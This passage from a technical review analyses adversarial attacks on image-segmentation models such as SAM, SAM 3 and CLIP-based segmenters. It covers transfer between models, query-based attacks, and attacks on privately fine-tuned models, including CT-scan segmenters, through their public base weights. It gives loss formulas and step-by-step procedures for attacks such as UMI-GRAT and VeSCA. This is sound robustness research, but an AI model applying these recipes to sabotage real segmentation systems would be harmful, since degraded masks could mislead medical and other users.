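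Lu and colleagues give no mIoU for unattacked images, so part of the difference between the columns may come from the larger models' better accuracy. Comparing UAD with Attack-SAM, the weakest attack on each model, reduces this problem. UAD's lead is 16.5 points on SAM-B, 11.1 on SAM-L and 9.8 on SAM-H. UAD therefore does weaken when it is transferred to a model of another size, and slightly more when the difference in size is greater.

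The deformed target helps mainly on the surrogate, SAM-B. UAD beats AA, which uses another image as the target, by 9.5 points on SAM-B but by only 4.6 on SAM-L and 3.9 on SAM-H. Some of that lead may not come from the deformation, since UAD pushes the features away from the original as well as towards the target.

PATA++ has no advantage over PATA in this test, although Zheng and colleagues found an advantage of 4 to 5 points. The two teams measured different things. Regularisation may help SAM-L reproduce the target's mask without doing more damage to the original mask.

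### Do targeted changes transfer better?

Lu and colleagues claim that targeted attacks, which move features towards a target, transfer better than untargeted attacks, which only move them away from the original. They compared AA, a targeted attack, with TAP, an untargeted one, on 100 images by measuring how similar the features were before and after each attack. AA changed the features of the surrogate and the victim by similar amounts, while TAP changed the surrogate's features but hardly affected the victim's.

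The mask scores support the claim. AA's lead over TAP is 2.4 points on SAM-B, 4.4 on SAM-L, 4.5 on SAM-H and 5.0 on FastSAM. The lead roughly doubles on the other models. If AA were only a stronger attack overall, its lead would probably shrink there, as UAD's lead over AA does. The evidence is narrow, because every perturbation came from SAM-B and the comparison covers only one family of untargeted attacks, since ILPD is a refinement of TAP.

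Their explanation is that natural images form a small region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. An untargeted attack can move features in a direction that affects only the surrogate. In another model, the change may act like ordinary noise, which SAM tolerates well. A step towards a real picture should have a similar effect on any model trained on real pictures. They expect classifiers to behave differently because a classifier's features separate categories, so even an untargeted attack that moves features away from "dog" tends to move them towards another category.

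This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A fixed target might help because it stops the attack from exploiting the surrogate's peculiarities, whether or not the target looks natural. Using a noise image as the target would distinguish the two explanations. If the resulting attacks transferred as well as those using a photograph, the manifold would explain little of the benefit. The closest test is a version of UAD without the control term, whose targets lose their natural shapes. Lu and colleagues call the resulting attacks weaker, but they show only what the target looks like and give no transfer scores. They also don't test the comparison with classifiers, since all the models in their experiments are promptable.

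### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1

Wang and colleagues tested their universal pattern, UCD, on SAM 3.1 without recomputing it. The table compares the result with that of the white-box attack on SAM 3, giving each loss as a percentage of the clean score.

| Test set | SAM 3: clean AP | SAM 3: attacked | Loss | SAM 3.1: clean AP | SAM 3.1: attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Co Gold | 65.7% | 18.7% | 72% | 59.9% | 14.4% | 76% |
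| LVIS | 64.0% | 30.5% | 52% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 57% |
| RefCOCO | 57.3% | 13.8% | 76% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 66% |
| PhraseCut | 34.3% | 9.4% | 73% | 26.1% | 7.4% | 72% |
| OpenImages | 75.9% | 21.2% | 72% | 58.8% | 13.1% | 78% |
| Average | 59.4% | 18.7% | 68% | 45.8% | 13.7% | 70% |

The pattern computed for SAM 3 is, on average, at least as effective on SAM 3.1. It cuts the average cgF1 by 59% on SAM 3 and 61% on SAM 3.1, and the relative drop is larger on SAM 3.1 for three of the five test sets. Wang and colleagues present this as black-box transfer and attribute it to the image features, score rule and mask geometry that the SAM 3 models share.

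A simpler explanation is that SAM 3.1 still uses SAM 3's image encoder, so an altered image would produce the same distorted features in both models. The detector that receives those features may also be similar or identical. The attack would then be close to a white-box attack.

The published descriptions of SAM 3.1 are consistent with this but don't settle it. Meta attributes the update's speed to a new way of tracking up to 16 objects in one pass, and its download page lists improvements only in video. In the code repository, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues describe SAM 3.1 as a new suite of improved checkpoints (files of trained weights) but don't say which parts changed. AEmotionStudio, which hosts an unofficial copy of the weights, makes the clearest statement. Its page, *SAM 3.1 — AEmotionStudio Mirror*, lists the image-detection model as unchanged.

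However, scores on unattacked images suggest that the image models in SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 are not entirely the same, because identical models should score about equally. Wang and colleagues measured an average AP of 59.4% for SAM 3 and 45.8% for SAM 3.1, although the average cgF1 was almost the same (50.3 and 51.7). Zhou and colleagues found that mIoU for phrase prompts on clean SA-Co images was 87.5% with SAM 3 and 72.7% with SAM 3.1. For clicks on clean YouTube images it was 74.2% and 53.6%, but for boxes it was nearly equal, at 88.2% and 87.5%.

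Something in the image path therefore differs, at least in these experiments. It could be the detector's weights, or only the code that runs the model and filters its output. Neither would rule out a shared encoder. Both sets of weights are available, so anyone can check whether the encoders match by comparing their parameters, or by encoding the same photograph with both models and comparing the features.

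Without that check, UCD's result on SAM 3.1 is weak evidence that the attack works on models whose weights the attacker lacks. It is good evidence that switching from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 doesn't protect a user from a pattern computed on the older model. The same caution applies to the strong transfer between trackers built from SAM 2, because those trackers share encoder weights.

Another possible reason for the lack of any decline is that UCD is a universal pattern, which may rely less on one model's peculiarities than a perturbation made for a single photograph does. Testing the pattern on a segmentation model with a separately trained encoder would show how much this matters.

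### Distilled copies

A distilled model could share the weaknesses of the model it was trained to imitate. MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, keeps the original mask decoder but has a new encoder, trained to reproduce the features of SAM's large one. Zheng and colleagues point out that distillation resembles their attack, PATA, which also brings one set of features close to another but changes the image instead of the network.

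However, a student can produce the same features as its teacher on ordinary photographs and still respond differently when someone changes each pixel slightly. Distillation on clean images trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, but whether an attack transfers between them depends on their gradients.

Zhou and colleagues used phrase prompts to test how AdvPCS transfers among SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and the distilled EfficientSAM3. They report that a pattern computed for one model also lowers the mIoU of the others, and they call the transfer notable.

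The main results suggest that attacks transfer much less effectively to EfficientSAM3 when the prompts are clicks or boxes. The table shows mIoU on still images at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

| Prompt | Dataset | SAM 3.1: clean | SAM 3.1: attacked | EfficientSAM3: clean | EfficientSAM3: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 72.7% | 0.6% | 75.1% | 11.2% |
| Click | YouTube | 53.6% | 1.7% | 53.4% | 36.6% |
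| Click | MOSE | 43.2% | 2.6% | 48.9% | 32.8% |
| Click | DAVIS | 42.0% | 0.6% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| Box | YouTube | 87.5% | 12.6% | 71.0% | 59.4% |
| Box | MOSE | 79.2% | 19.1% | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.5% | 14.9% | 66.0% | 52.9% |

Zhou and colleagues don't say explicitly which model each of these patterns came from. They probably computed a new pattern for each model, because they describe the cross-model grid as a separate test. In that case, a pattern from SAM 3 would be unlikely to do better on EfficientSAM3 than EfficientSAM3's own pattern, which lowers the scores for clicks and boxes by only 10 to 17 points. If the patterns came from SAM 3, the table measures transfer directly. Either way, the distilled copy resists the attack when prompted with clicks or boxes, but not when prompted with phrases.

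The grid covers only the SAM 3 family and its distilled relative. Zhou and colleagues warn that AdvPCS may not work on SAM or SAM 2, because it targets the prediction of whether a concept is present, which those models don't make.

### A different architecture

Of the models Lu and colleagues attacked, FastSAM is the least similar to SAM-B, the model on which they computed the UAD attack. At first sight, it is also the easiest to attack. UAD reduced its mIoU to 28.8%, compared with 51.5% for SAM-B itself. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM is less robust because it was trained on only 2% of SA-1B.

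The low score probably has more to do with FastSAM's ordinary accuracy on this test, since many of its masks may have been useless before any attack. Even under the weakest attack, its mIoU was only 38.1% and 48% of its masks had an IoU below 10%, compared with 60% under UAD.

UAD lowered mIoU by 9.3 points more than the weakest attack did on FastSAM, and by 9.8 points more on SAM-H. This small difference fits the expectation that attacks transfer less well to models that differ more from the one used to create them. But the order reverses in relative terms, since mIoU was 24% lower under UAD than under the weakest attack on FastSAM and 12% lower on SAM-H. The models' scores on clean images are missing, so it's impossible to tell which comparison is the better guide, and the test doesn't establish how well attacks carry over to a different architecture.

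### Querying SAM instead

*Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, by Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024), includes two attacks that don't use SAM's weights. The researchers took 100 photographs from SAM's training data, each showing one person, and tried to invert the mask so that SAM would select the background instead of the person. A detector, Grounding DINO, turned a word such as "person" into a box, which they kept fixed while they attacked SAM.

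One of these attacks, SIMBA, learns from the victim's responses:

1. Pick a random pattern from a fixed set of independent ones. Jankowski and colleagues favoured smooth, low-frequency patterns.
2. Add a small amount of it to the image and query the model.
3. Keep the change if the mask moves closer to the goal. Otherwise, try subtracting the pattern, and discard it if that doesn't help either.
4. Repeat with another pattern.

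The other, EBAD, uses PGD to fool several surrogate models at once. The surrogates were conventional networks from earlier experiments, none of them promptable. One was ResNet-101, which has 44.5 million parameters to SAM's 636 million.

The table compares both with two white-box attacks for the prompt "person". IoU measures overlap with SAM's mask on the clean image. The typical change is the square root of the reported mean squared change, on a 0–255 scale.

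| Attack | Uses SAM's weights | IoU | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | Yes | 1.4% | 3.6 | 12 |
| FIGA | Yes | 1.7% | 2.6 | 254 |
| SIMBA | No | 67.0% | 54 | 226 |
| EBAD | No | 96.0% | 172 | 248 |

An attacker who has SAM's weights can remove the person from the mask with an almost invisible change to the image. SIMBA, which doesn't use the weights, changes the image enough for anyone to notice and still leaves two-thirds of the overlap. Qiao and colleagues did almost as much damage with heavy random noise, although they tested SAM in segment-everything mode.

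SIMBA is at a severe disadvantage to gradient-based attacks because each query tests one pattern, whereas a gradient covers all 3.1 million colour values at once. The search would be harder still if a service returned only finished masks. Many small changes shift the logits without moving any pixel across the threshold, so the attacker would see no difference and discard a useful step. Jankowski and colleagues conclude that SAM resists black-box attacks, but they tested only one, and a more efficient search might do better.

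EBAD barely affected SAM's masks. Jankowski and colleagues attribute this to the difference between SAM and the much smaller surrogates, which fits the idea that attacks transfer less well between models that differ more. But they report a typical pixel change of 172 out of 255, which would make most photographs unrecognisable, and it is hard to believe that SAM would still return 96% of the original mask. They may have compared images whose pixel values were on different scales. The result is therefore poor evidence about how well attacks transfer from surrogates with unrelated architectures.

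Jankowski and colleagues' own method, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), combines two white-box attacks. At each step, it changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. If it changed one pixel per step, it would be the same as JSMA, a slow attack that picks pixels individually, and if it changed all of them, it would be the same as FGSM. They settled on 2,653 pixels per step and a step size of 5. The average change is small, but some pixels change almost from black to white, so FIGA far exceeds the usual perturbation budget.

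FIGA also depends more on the prompt than repeated FGSM does. When the researchers reused the images with the words "human" and "man", the IoU rose to 19% for both, compared with 5.7% and 3.3% for repeated FGSM. SAM receives only the detector's box, so the new words can affect its output only by shifting that box. FIGA needs SAM's gradients at every step, so its success is not evidence that an attack can work without access to the weights.

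### Closed commercial services

None of these researchers attacked a closed commercial segmentation service. The models they treated as hidden were all open ones whose weights they chose not to use. A commercial service might compress or crop the image before segmenting it, limit the number of queries, or run a model that nobody outside the company has examined, any of which would make the attack harder.

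A company could also run one of Meta's released models, perhaps after further training. The attacker would then have a surrogate much closer to the victim than SAM-B is to SAM-L, even if the company never published its own weights.

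## Are models built on open weights easier to attack?

Suppose a company fine-tunes SAM (continues its training) on CT scans and keeps the new weights secret. An attacker can't download the company's model, but can download the original SAM, use it to compute a perturbation, and add that perturbation to a scan.

In published tests, perturbations computed this way removed nearly all the correct masks of a model adapted to CT scans. They also seriously degraded the masks of a model whose developers had retrained SAM's whole encoder. Few experiments include a model that wasn't built on open weights, so it is less clear whether models that were are easier to attack.

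Researchers first studied this threat with image classifiers. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attacker who has a public encoder but doesn't know its training data or the task it was later adapted for. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) keeps that assumption but counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacks below have the easier goal of making the output wrong in any way.

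### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

A developer can adapt an encoder in several ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all its weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, a rank-4 correction has about 8,200 trainable numbers instead of about a million. Adapters are small extra layers that the developer trains while the original layers stay fixed. The developer can also freeze the encoder and train only the part that turns features into masks.

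In all these cases, the new encoder starts as an exact copy of the public one, and training usually changes it only moderately, so a perturbation that distorts the public encoder's features will probably distort the new encoder's too. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of these attacks to this limited change and calls the situation "quasi-white-box". If the encoder is frozen, the attacker knows exactly how each pixel affects the features and lacks only the final part of the model.

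Even so, the two models' gradients differ. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, show where the difference comes from. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. For an encoder with two layers, let J₁ and J₂ be the original derivatives, H₁ and H₂ the changes from fine-tuning, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the features:

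original gradient = g · J₂ · J₁

fine-tuned gradient = g · (J₂ + H₂) · (J₁ + H₁)

difference = g · (J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁)

SAM's encoders have 12 to 32 transformer blocks, so these terms can add up and flip some of the signs that the attack relies on. Small gradient entries flip most easily. If the original gradient for two colour values is (3, −1) and fine-tuning adds (0.5, 2), the new gradient is (3.5, 1). An attacker using the original gradient still changes the first value in the right direction but the second in the wrong one.

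The formula doesn't give the size of the difference, which depends on the new task. When Xia and colleagues applied an ordinary encoder attack to models fine-tuned for CT scans and for shadows, it changed those models' features much less than it changed SAM's. The attack was almost as effective on a model that finds camouflaged animals in ordinary photographs as it was on SAM. Those photographs resemble SAM's training images, so fine-tuning probably changed the model less.

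### UMI-GRAT: a prepared start and noisy gradients

In Xia and colleagues' attack, UMI-GRAT, the attacker first prepares a universal pattern on the public SAM, then uses that pattern as the starting point for attacking each image.

The preparation uses 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 10,000 from SA-1B. For each image, the attacker makes two copies of the current pattern and improves them separately:

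1. The first copy takes five gradient steps that increase the change in the encoder's features. This favours a pattern that becomes strong after a little adjustment.
2. The second copy makes the smallest adjustment that pushes the feature change above a set threshold. This favours a pattern that already works on most images.
3. The attacker replaces the pattern with the average of the two copies.

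If a colour value in the pattern is 4 and the copies end at 6 and 3, the new value is 4.5. This procedure comes from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that looks for a starting point from which a few steps lead to a good solution.

To attack a particular image, the attacker first adjusts the pattern with one step meant to bring the image's features closer to those of typical photographs. Ten more steps then increase the gradient-robust loss. Let dᵢ be the change that the perturbation causes in the output of layer i, and m the number of layers:

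L = ‖ dₘ + (1 / (m − 1)) · Σᵢ εᵢ · dᵢ ‖, where the sum covers every layer except the last

An ordinary encoder attack increases only dₘ, the change in the final features. UMI-GRAT adds the changes in earlier layers, multiplied by random noise εᵢ, which the attacker redraws at each step. The noise represents the unknown effect of fine-tuning, so the perturbation doesn't depend too heavily on the exact gradient of the original SAM.

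This explanation is plausible, but the loss also makes the attacker disturb the earlier layers directly, which might help even without the noise. Replacing the random multipliers with fixed ones would separate the two effects, but Xia and colleagues don't report that test.

### What UMI-GRAT does to each task

All the victim models had newly trained mask decoders. The CT model used LoRA on SAM's smallest encoder, and the others used adapters on its largest. The table gives the results at a perturbation budget of 10/255. It also includes a plain momentum-based attack on the encoder and, for each row, the best of five earlier attacks.

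| Task | Measure | Clean | Plain attack | Best earlier attack | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | Dice | 81.9% | 40.8% | 25.7% | 5.2% |
| Shadows (ISTD) | Balanced error | 1.4% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| Camouflage (COD10K) | Structure score | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| Camouflage (CAMO) | Structure score | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.329 |
| Camouflage (CHAMELEON) | Structure score | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.332 |

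A stronger attack produces a lower Dice score and a lower structure score, which compares the mask's shape with the annotated object's. It also raises the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels.

On CT scans, the plain attack had already halved the score, and UMI-GRAT clearly improves on earlier attacks. On camouflaged objects, the plain attack does almost as well as UMI-GRAT, and an earlier method has a slightly better structure score on two of the three datasets. This fits the measured feature changes, since there was little drift to correct.

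In the shadow result, the model was still right about most pixels. Its balanced error was 12.5%, almost nine times the error on clean images, but random guessing would give about 50%. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, an earlier attack that averages gradients from several nearby images, raised the error to 34.0%.

Most of the gain on CT scans comes from the gradient-robust loss. Adding only this loss to the plain attack lowered Dice from 40.8% to 6.3%, while adding only the prepared pattern lowered it to 37.5%. The pattern may have helped less because Xia and colleagues prepared it on SAM's largest encoder, whereas the CT model descends from the smallest. On shadows, the pattern and the loss produced errors of 4.7% and 8.1% separately and 12.5% together.

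Apart from the preparation, the attack took only 0.36 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 0.32 seconds for the plain attack.

### A region of attacks instead of a single one

Fine-tuning SAM might slightly shift its weak spots, so a single image optimised against the original could fail against the fine-tuned model. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeSCA, an attack that instead looks for a whole region of altered images that work on SAM, because a broad region is more likely to overlap with the fine-tuned model's weak spots.

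VeSCA represents the region with simplices. A triangle is a simplex with three corners, or vertices, and a tetrahedron is one with four. In VeSCA, each vertex is a complete altered version of the same photograph, and the points inside the simplex are weighted averages of the vertices. If all the vertices are within the perturbation budget, so is every average. VeSCA uses four simplices with four vertices each, which together form the simplicial complex.

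The attacker builds it as follows:

1. Find the first vertex with ten gradient steps. These move the encoder's features away from those of the clean image and towards the average features of 40 random images from SA-1B.
2. Create the first vertices of the other three simplices by cutting the first altered image into small patches and rotating them at random.
3. Add a vertex to a simplex at the average of its existing vertices, then move it with ten more steps. From the third vertex onwards, these steps increase a combination of the attack's strength and the simplex's volume.
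4. Repeat until the simplex has four vertices.

For a simplex S, the combined objective is:

maximise: average over points x′ in S of L( φ(x′), φ(x) ) + λ · log(volume of S)

Here φ is SAM's encoder, x is the clean image, and L is the distance between features. The attacker estimates the average from random points inside the simplex. Without the volume term, the vertices could end up close together and represent little more than one image.

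The attacker produces the final image by averaging the vertices with random weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution set so that every combination is equally likely. If one colour value changes by +10, +10, −10 and +2 at the four vertices and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the final change is 4 + 3 − 2 + 0.2 = 5.2. Averaging therefore tends to leave part of the budget unused, so it helps only if the gain from better transfer outweighs the loss from smaller changes.

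### How much VeSCA adds

Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA with UMI-GRAT at the same budget of 10/255. Besides the shadow and camouflage models, they attacked SAM-Road, which finds roads in satellite images with a fully fine-tuned encoder, and Grounded-SAM, which uses SAM's encoder unchanged.

| Task | Encoder | Measure | Clean | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows (ISTD) | Adapters | Balanced error | 1.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
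| Camouflage (CAMO) | Adapters | Structure score | 0.847 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Camouflage (CHAMELEON) | Adapters | Structure score | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Roads | Fully fine-tuned | Recall | 67.9% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Objects named in text | Original | Mask AP | 51.3% | 32.8% | 28.9% |

VeSCA is slightly stronger in every row. The largest improvement Qin and colleagues report, 12.7%, is relative and amounts to 2.9 percentage points of recall on the road task. The difference on CHAMELEON may be chance, because it is only 0.005 on a dataset of 76 images, and UMI-GRAT's score varied by about that much between random seeds in Xia and colleagues' tests.

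The main source of the gain may be the pull towards SA-1B's average features rather than the simplicial complex. On the shadow task, the complex combined with patch rotation gave an error of 6.3%, and adding the pull raised it to 13.2%. Qin and colleagues' ablation doesn't include the pull without the complex, so a single image optimised in the same way might do nearly as well. The result resembles Lu and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better between models when they move features towards a target instead of only away from the original.

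VeSCA needs 40 reference images for preparation, compared with 20,000 for UMI-GRAT. But it takes about twice as long per step on each image, even when four graphics cards each handle one simplex.

The last two rows of the table are surprising because SAM-Road lost 70% of its score although its encoder had changed, while Grounded-SAM lost 44% with exactly the encoder that the attacker has. This is probably partly because Grounded-SAM has a separate detector that VeSCA doesn't target, so SAM may still receive a good box. The tasks and metrics also differ, so these rows don't show that a fully fine-tuned encoder is easier to attack than the original, but SAM-Road's loss does show that full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee safety.

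### Attacking through CLIP

Many segmentation models that accept text are built on CLIP rather than SAM. An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes a list of category names and assigns one to each pixel, often using CLIP's image encoder to match pixels to words. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations using only CLIP's image encoder and tested them on eleven such models. The attack uses no text, so it doesn't depend on which categories the user names.

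Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment, compares the features of each image patch before and after the attack. The attacker minimises:

L = Σ over layers l, Σ over patches p of cos( f(l, p), f′(l, p) )

Here f(l, p) is the vector for patch p in layer l on the clean image, and f′(l, p) is the corresponding vector on the altered image. Hu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths, because CLIP's training also uses it.

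Treating the patches separately prevents a few of them from dominating. Suppose one patch has a vector of length 10 and another a vector of length 1, and the attack reverses only the first. If both were joined into one long vector, the cosine would be −99/101, or about −0.98, and the attack would look almost complete. Summing the cosines of the separate patches gives −1 + 1 = 0, so the attacker still has a reason to disturb the second patch, which could contain the object the user wants to segment.

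The experiments support this design. On COCO-Stuff, one version of CAT-Seg scored 46.2% mIoU without an attack. The patch-level attack reduced this to 4.2%, compared with 12.1% for the version with joined vectors and 27.3% for an attack on squared distance. Attacking only the last layer was also less effective than attacking every layer, leaving 11.2%.

### Which CLIP-based models resisted

Hu and colleagues used two CLIP encoders as surrogates, the transformer ViT-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The table gives mIoU for some of the victim models on Pascal Context, a dataset of everyday scenes with 59 categories, at a budget of 8/255.

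| Victim | Its encoder | Clean | Attack from ViT-B | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | ViT-B | 54.1% | 6.1% | 30.8% |
| SAN | ViT-L | 57.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| ZSSeg | ViT-B | 46.9% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| CAT-Seg | ViT-L | 62.0% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| SED | ConvNeXt-L | 60.9% | 26.1% | 10.4% |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% |
| SimSeg | ViT-B | 26.2% | 11.3% | 19.4% |

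The attack usually works best when the surrogate and the victim have the same architecture. FC-CLIP, for example, keeps 24.8% under the attack from ViT-B but almost nothing under the one from ConvNeXt-L, its own architecture. For ZSSeg, however, the attack from the other architecture is slightly stronger. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder could try several.

SimSeg kept the largest share of its clean score, 43% under the stronger attack. On COCO-Stuff, the attack from ViT-B only lowered its mIoU from 29.7% to 20.0%. This may be because SimSeg's encoder isn't built on a public CLIP model. The encoder comes in a small size, ViT-S, that OpenAI never released for CLIP. SimSeg's training on captions instead of pixel-level labels seems less likely to be the reason, since SegCLIP and TCL also learned from captions and fell to 1.8% and 4.9% on Pascal Context. Hu and colleagues don't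 discuss the cause.

The most direct evidence on whether shared origins matter comes from repeating the attack with surrogates that had the same architecture but were trained to classify ImageNet photographs instead of matching images with captions. On COCO-Stuff, CAT-Seg kept 24.4% under the attack from the classifier and 4.2% under the attack from CLIP, while FC-CLIP kept 40.4% and 0.6%. A surrogate trained like CLIP is therefore much more effective for attacking models built on CLIP than one that only shares its architecture.

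This still doesn't quite test the effect of shared weights. The surrogates came from a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, and a victim with a matching architecture may have used other CLIP weights. Similar training alone might create common weaknesses. If so, a company that trained a private encoder the same way as a public one would be less protected than it expected.

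### What the attacker has to know

None of the three attacks uses the victim model's weights, its training data or any queries to it. All three need the image and a related public encoder, but their other requirements differ.

| | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA | Patch attack on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | SAM's encoder | SAM's encoder | A CLIP image encoder |
| Additional images | 20,000 | 40 | None |
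| Budget | 10/255 | 10/255 | 8/255 |
| Gradient steps | 10 per image | 10 per vertex | 250 per image |

The attacker also has to guess which public model the victim was built on, including its size in the case of SAM. When Xia and colleagues attacked the original models in segment-everything mode, a perturbation computed on the smallest SAM left an mIoU of 2.2% on that model and 15.4% on the largest. The attack on the largest model was still strong, and it transferred far better than the attacks Lu and colleagues tested with clicks and boxes, so a wrong guess about the size may not protect the victim. A company that doesn't disclose which public model it used makes the attacker's task somewhat harder, but there are few popular encoders to try.

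### Full fine-tuning, adapters or a frozen encoder

The SAM experiments don't show which way of adapting an encoder leaves a model easiest to attack, because each task used only one method. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared three on image classifiers: full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer (a type of adapter). They adapted encoders to ten datasets and attacked the resulting models at 10/255, using only the original encoders. The table shows the average share of images that the models misclassified.

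| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (one universal pattern) | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| NRDM (one layer's features) | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Full fine-tuning gives the lowest error under all three attacks, which fits the idea that changing more of the encoder makes the public gradients less useful. But its advantage is 12 to 16 points under the weakest attack and only about 2 under the strongest. For encoders originally trained on labelled images, the strongest attack did slightly better against full fine-tuning. The error rates also include images that the models would have misclassified without an attack.

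A frozen encoder should be the easiest to attack, since the attacker has an exact copy of it. Zhou and colleagues froze a public encoder and trained only the final layer on attacked images to make the classifier more robust, but two universal attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. They didn't compare this approach with LoRA or adapters under the same attack.

Security is therefore a weak reason to choose full fine-tuning when adapting SAM. It may help a little against a weak attack, but SAM-Road was fully fine-tuned and its recall still fell from 67.9% to 20.0% under attack. Accuracy and training cost are better reasons to choose one method over another. With any method, keeping the new weights secret should not count as protection against someone who has SAM's original weights.

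## Why do papers report different strengths for the same attack?

Two teams tested UAP-SAM2, a universal attack designed for SAM 2, on SAM 3 and got very different results. Wang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for UCD, found that it lowered mask AP with phrase prompts only from 65.7% to 57.3% on the SACo-Gold test set. Zhou and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for AdvPCS, found that it lowered mIoU with phrase prompts from 68.5% to 1.2% on SA-Co videos.

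Differences in the amount of training and in how each team adapted the attack to SAM 3 are the more likely causes of this gap. The different budgets and metrics probably explain only a small part of it.

### The baselines that both teams tested

Wang and colleagues used still images, but the choice between images and video doesn't explain the conflict, because Zhou and colleagues also ran UAP-SAM2 on separate SA-Co frames. There it lowered mIoU for phrase prompts from 87.5% to less than 5%. The table compares the two teams' results on still images with phrase prompts. Each loss is a percentage of the clean score.

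| Attack | Wang and colleagues: AP | Loss | Zhou and colleagues: mIoU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | – | 87.5% | – |
| DarkSAM | 65.4% | 0.4% | 70.2% | 20% |
| S-RA | 61.5% | 6% | 21.6% | 75% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 57.3% | 13% | Below 5% | Over 94% |
| The team's own attack | 18.7% | 72% | 0.1% | Over 99% |

The teams agree that DarkSAM is the weakest of the three attacks, S-RA is stronger, and UAP-SAM2 is the strongest. They also agree that DarkSAM does limited damage to SAM 3, which is plausible because it was already weak on SAM 2. They disagree about how much damage S-RA and UAP-SAM2 do.

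Other measurements of UAP-SAM2 agree closely on videos but differ on still images. Shen, Liu and Ding also recomputed the attack for SAM 3 at 10/255, and it lowered the score for a click on DAVIS videos from 72.1 to 23.9. Zhou and colleagues measured a fall in mIoU from 69.7% to 24.2% for the same kind of prompt on the same dataset. The metrics differ slightly, but the close match supports the higher estimate of the attack's strength. For clicks on still images, however, the original UAP-SAM2 experiments by Zhou and colleagues left an average mIoU of 39% to 43% on three versions of SAM 2, while the corresponding scores on SAM 3 are all below 5%. SAM 3 may be easier to attack, or the longer training in the AdvPCS experiments may have made the pattern stronger.

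### How much could each difference explain?

Wang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, and Zhou and colleagues used 10/255. UCD's average AP was 18.7% at 8/255 and 5.8% at 16/255. Interpolating between these gives a rough estimate of 13% to 16% at 10/255, so the larger budget would lower UCD's average AP by about 3 to 6 points.

A weaker attack might gain more from the extra budget. With UCD, AP fell by 38 points between 4/255 and 8/255, or 9.5 points for each additional 1/255. If AP fell at the same rate with UAP-SAM2, another 2/255 would lower it by about 19 points, which would still leave almost 40% on SACo-Gold.

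The difference would be larger if Wang and colleagues applied their budget on a scale other than the usual 0–1. They give it "in normalized pixel units", which could mean pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, as developers often do. The conventional budget on that scale is 8/255. The phrase could also mean those values after subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which many developers do before the image enters the network. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 8/255 on this second scale is only 4/255 on the first.

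Their formulas support the conventional meaning, since they define the image on a scale from 0 to 1, add the pattern and clip the result to that range. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) also uses "normalized" for values between 0 and 1. So the wording probably doesn't change the real budget, although only the code could confirm this.

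The amount of training differs far more. Wang and colleagues updated the pattern twice on each of 100 images, or 200 times in total. For their image attacks, Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over 1,500 frames. At one frame per update, that is 22,500 updates, more than a hundred times as many. They found that AdvPCS improved rapidly in the early passes and levelled off after 15. They didn't report the same test for UAP-SAM2, but 200 updates would be less than a seventh of one pass.

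Wang and colleagues also took large steps. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each value, with a learning rate of 0.03. Adam's first step changes a value by about the learning rate, so it can move a value from zero almost to its limit of 0.031, which makes fine adjustments difficult.

But GRAT, an encoder attack by Xia and colleagues, succeeded under the same conditions. When Wang and colleagues converted it into a universal attack, it left SAM 3 with an AP of 24.0% on SACo-Gold. Their budget and 200 updates were therefore enough for a strong attack. UAP-SAM2 also attacks the encoder's features, so its weak result suggests that its combination of losses needed more training, different settings or a different adaptation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test GRAT, so we can't use it to find out how the two evaluations differ.

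Adapting UAP-SAM2 to SAM 3 requires several choices:

- The attacker must decide which of SAM 3's candidate masks to attack and whether to lower their scores as well.
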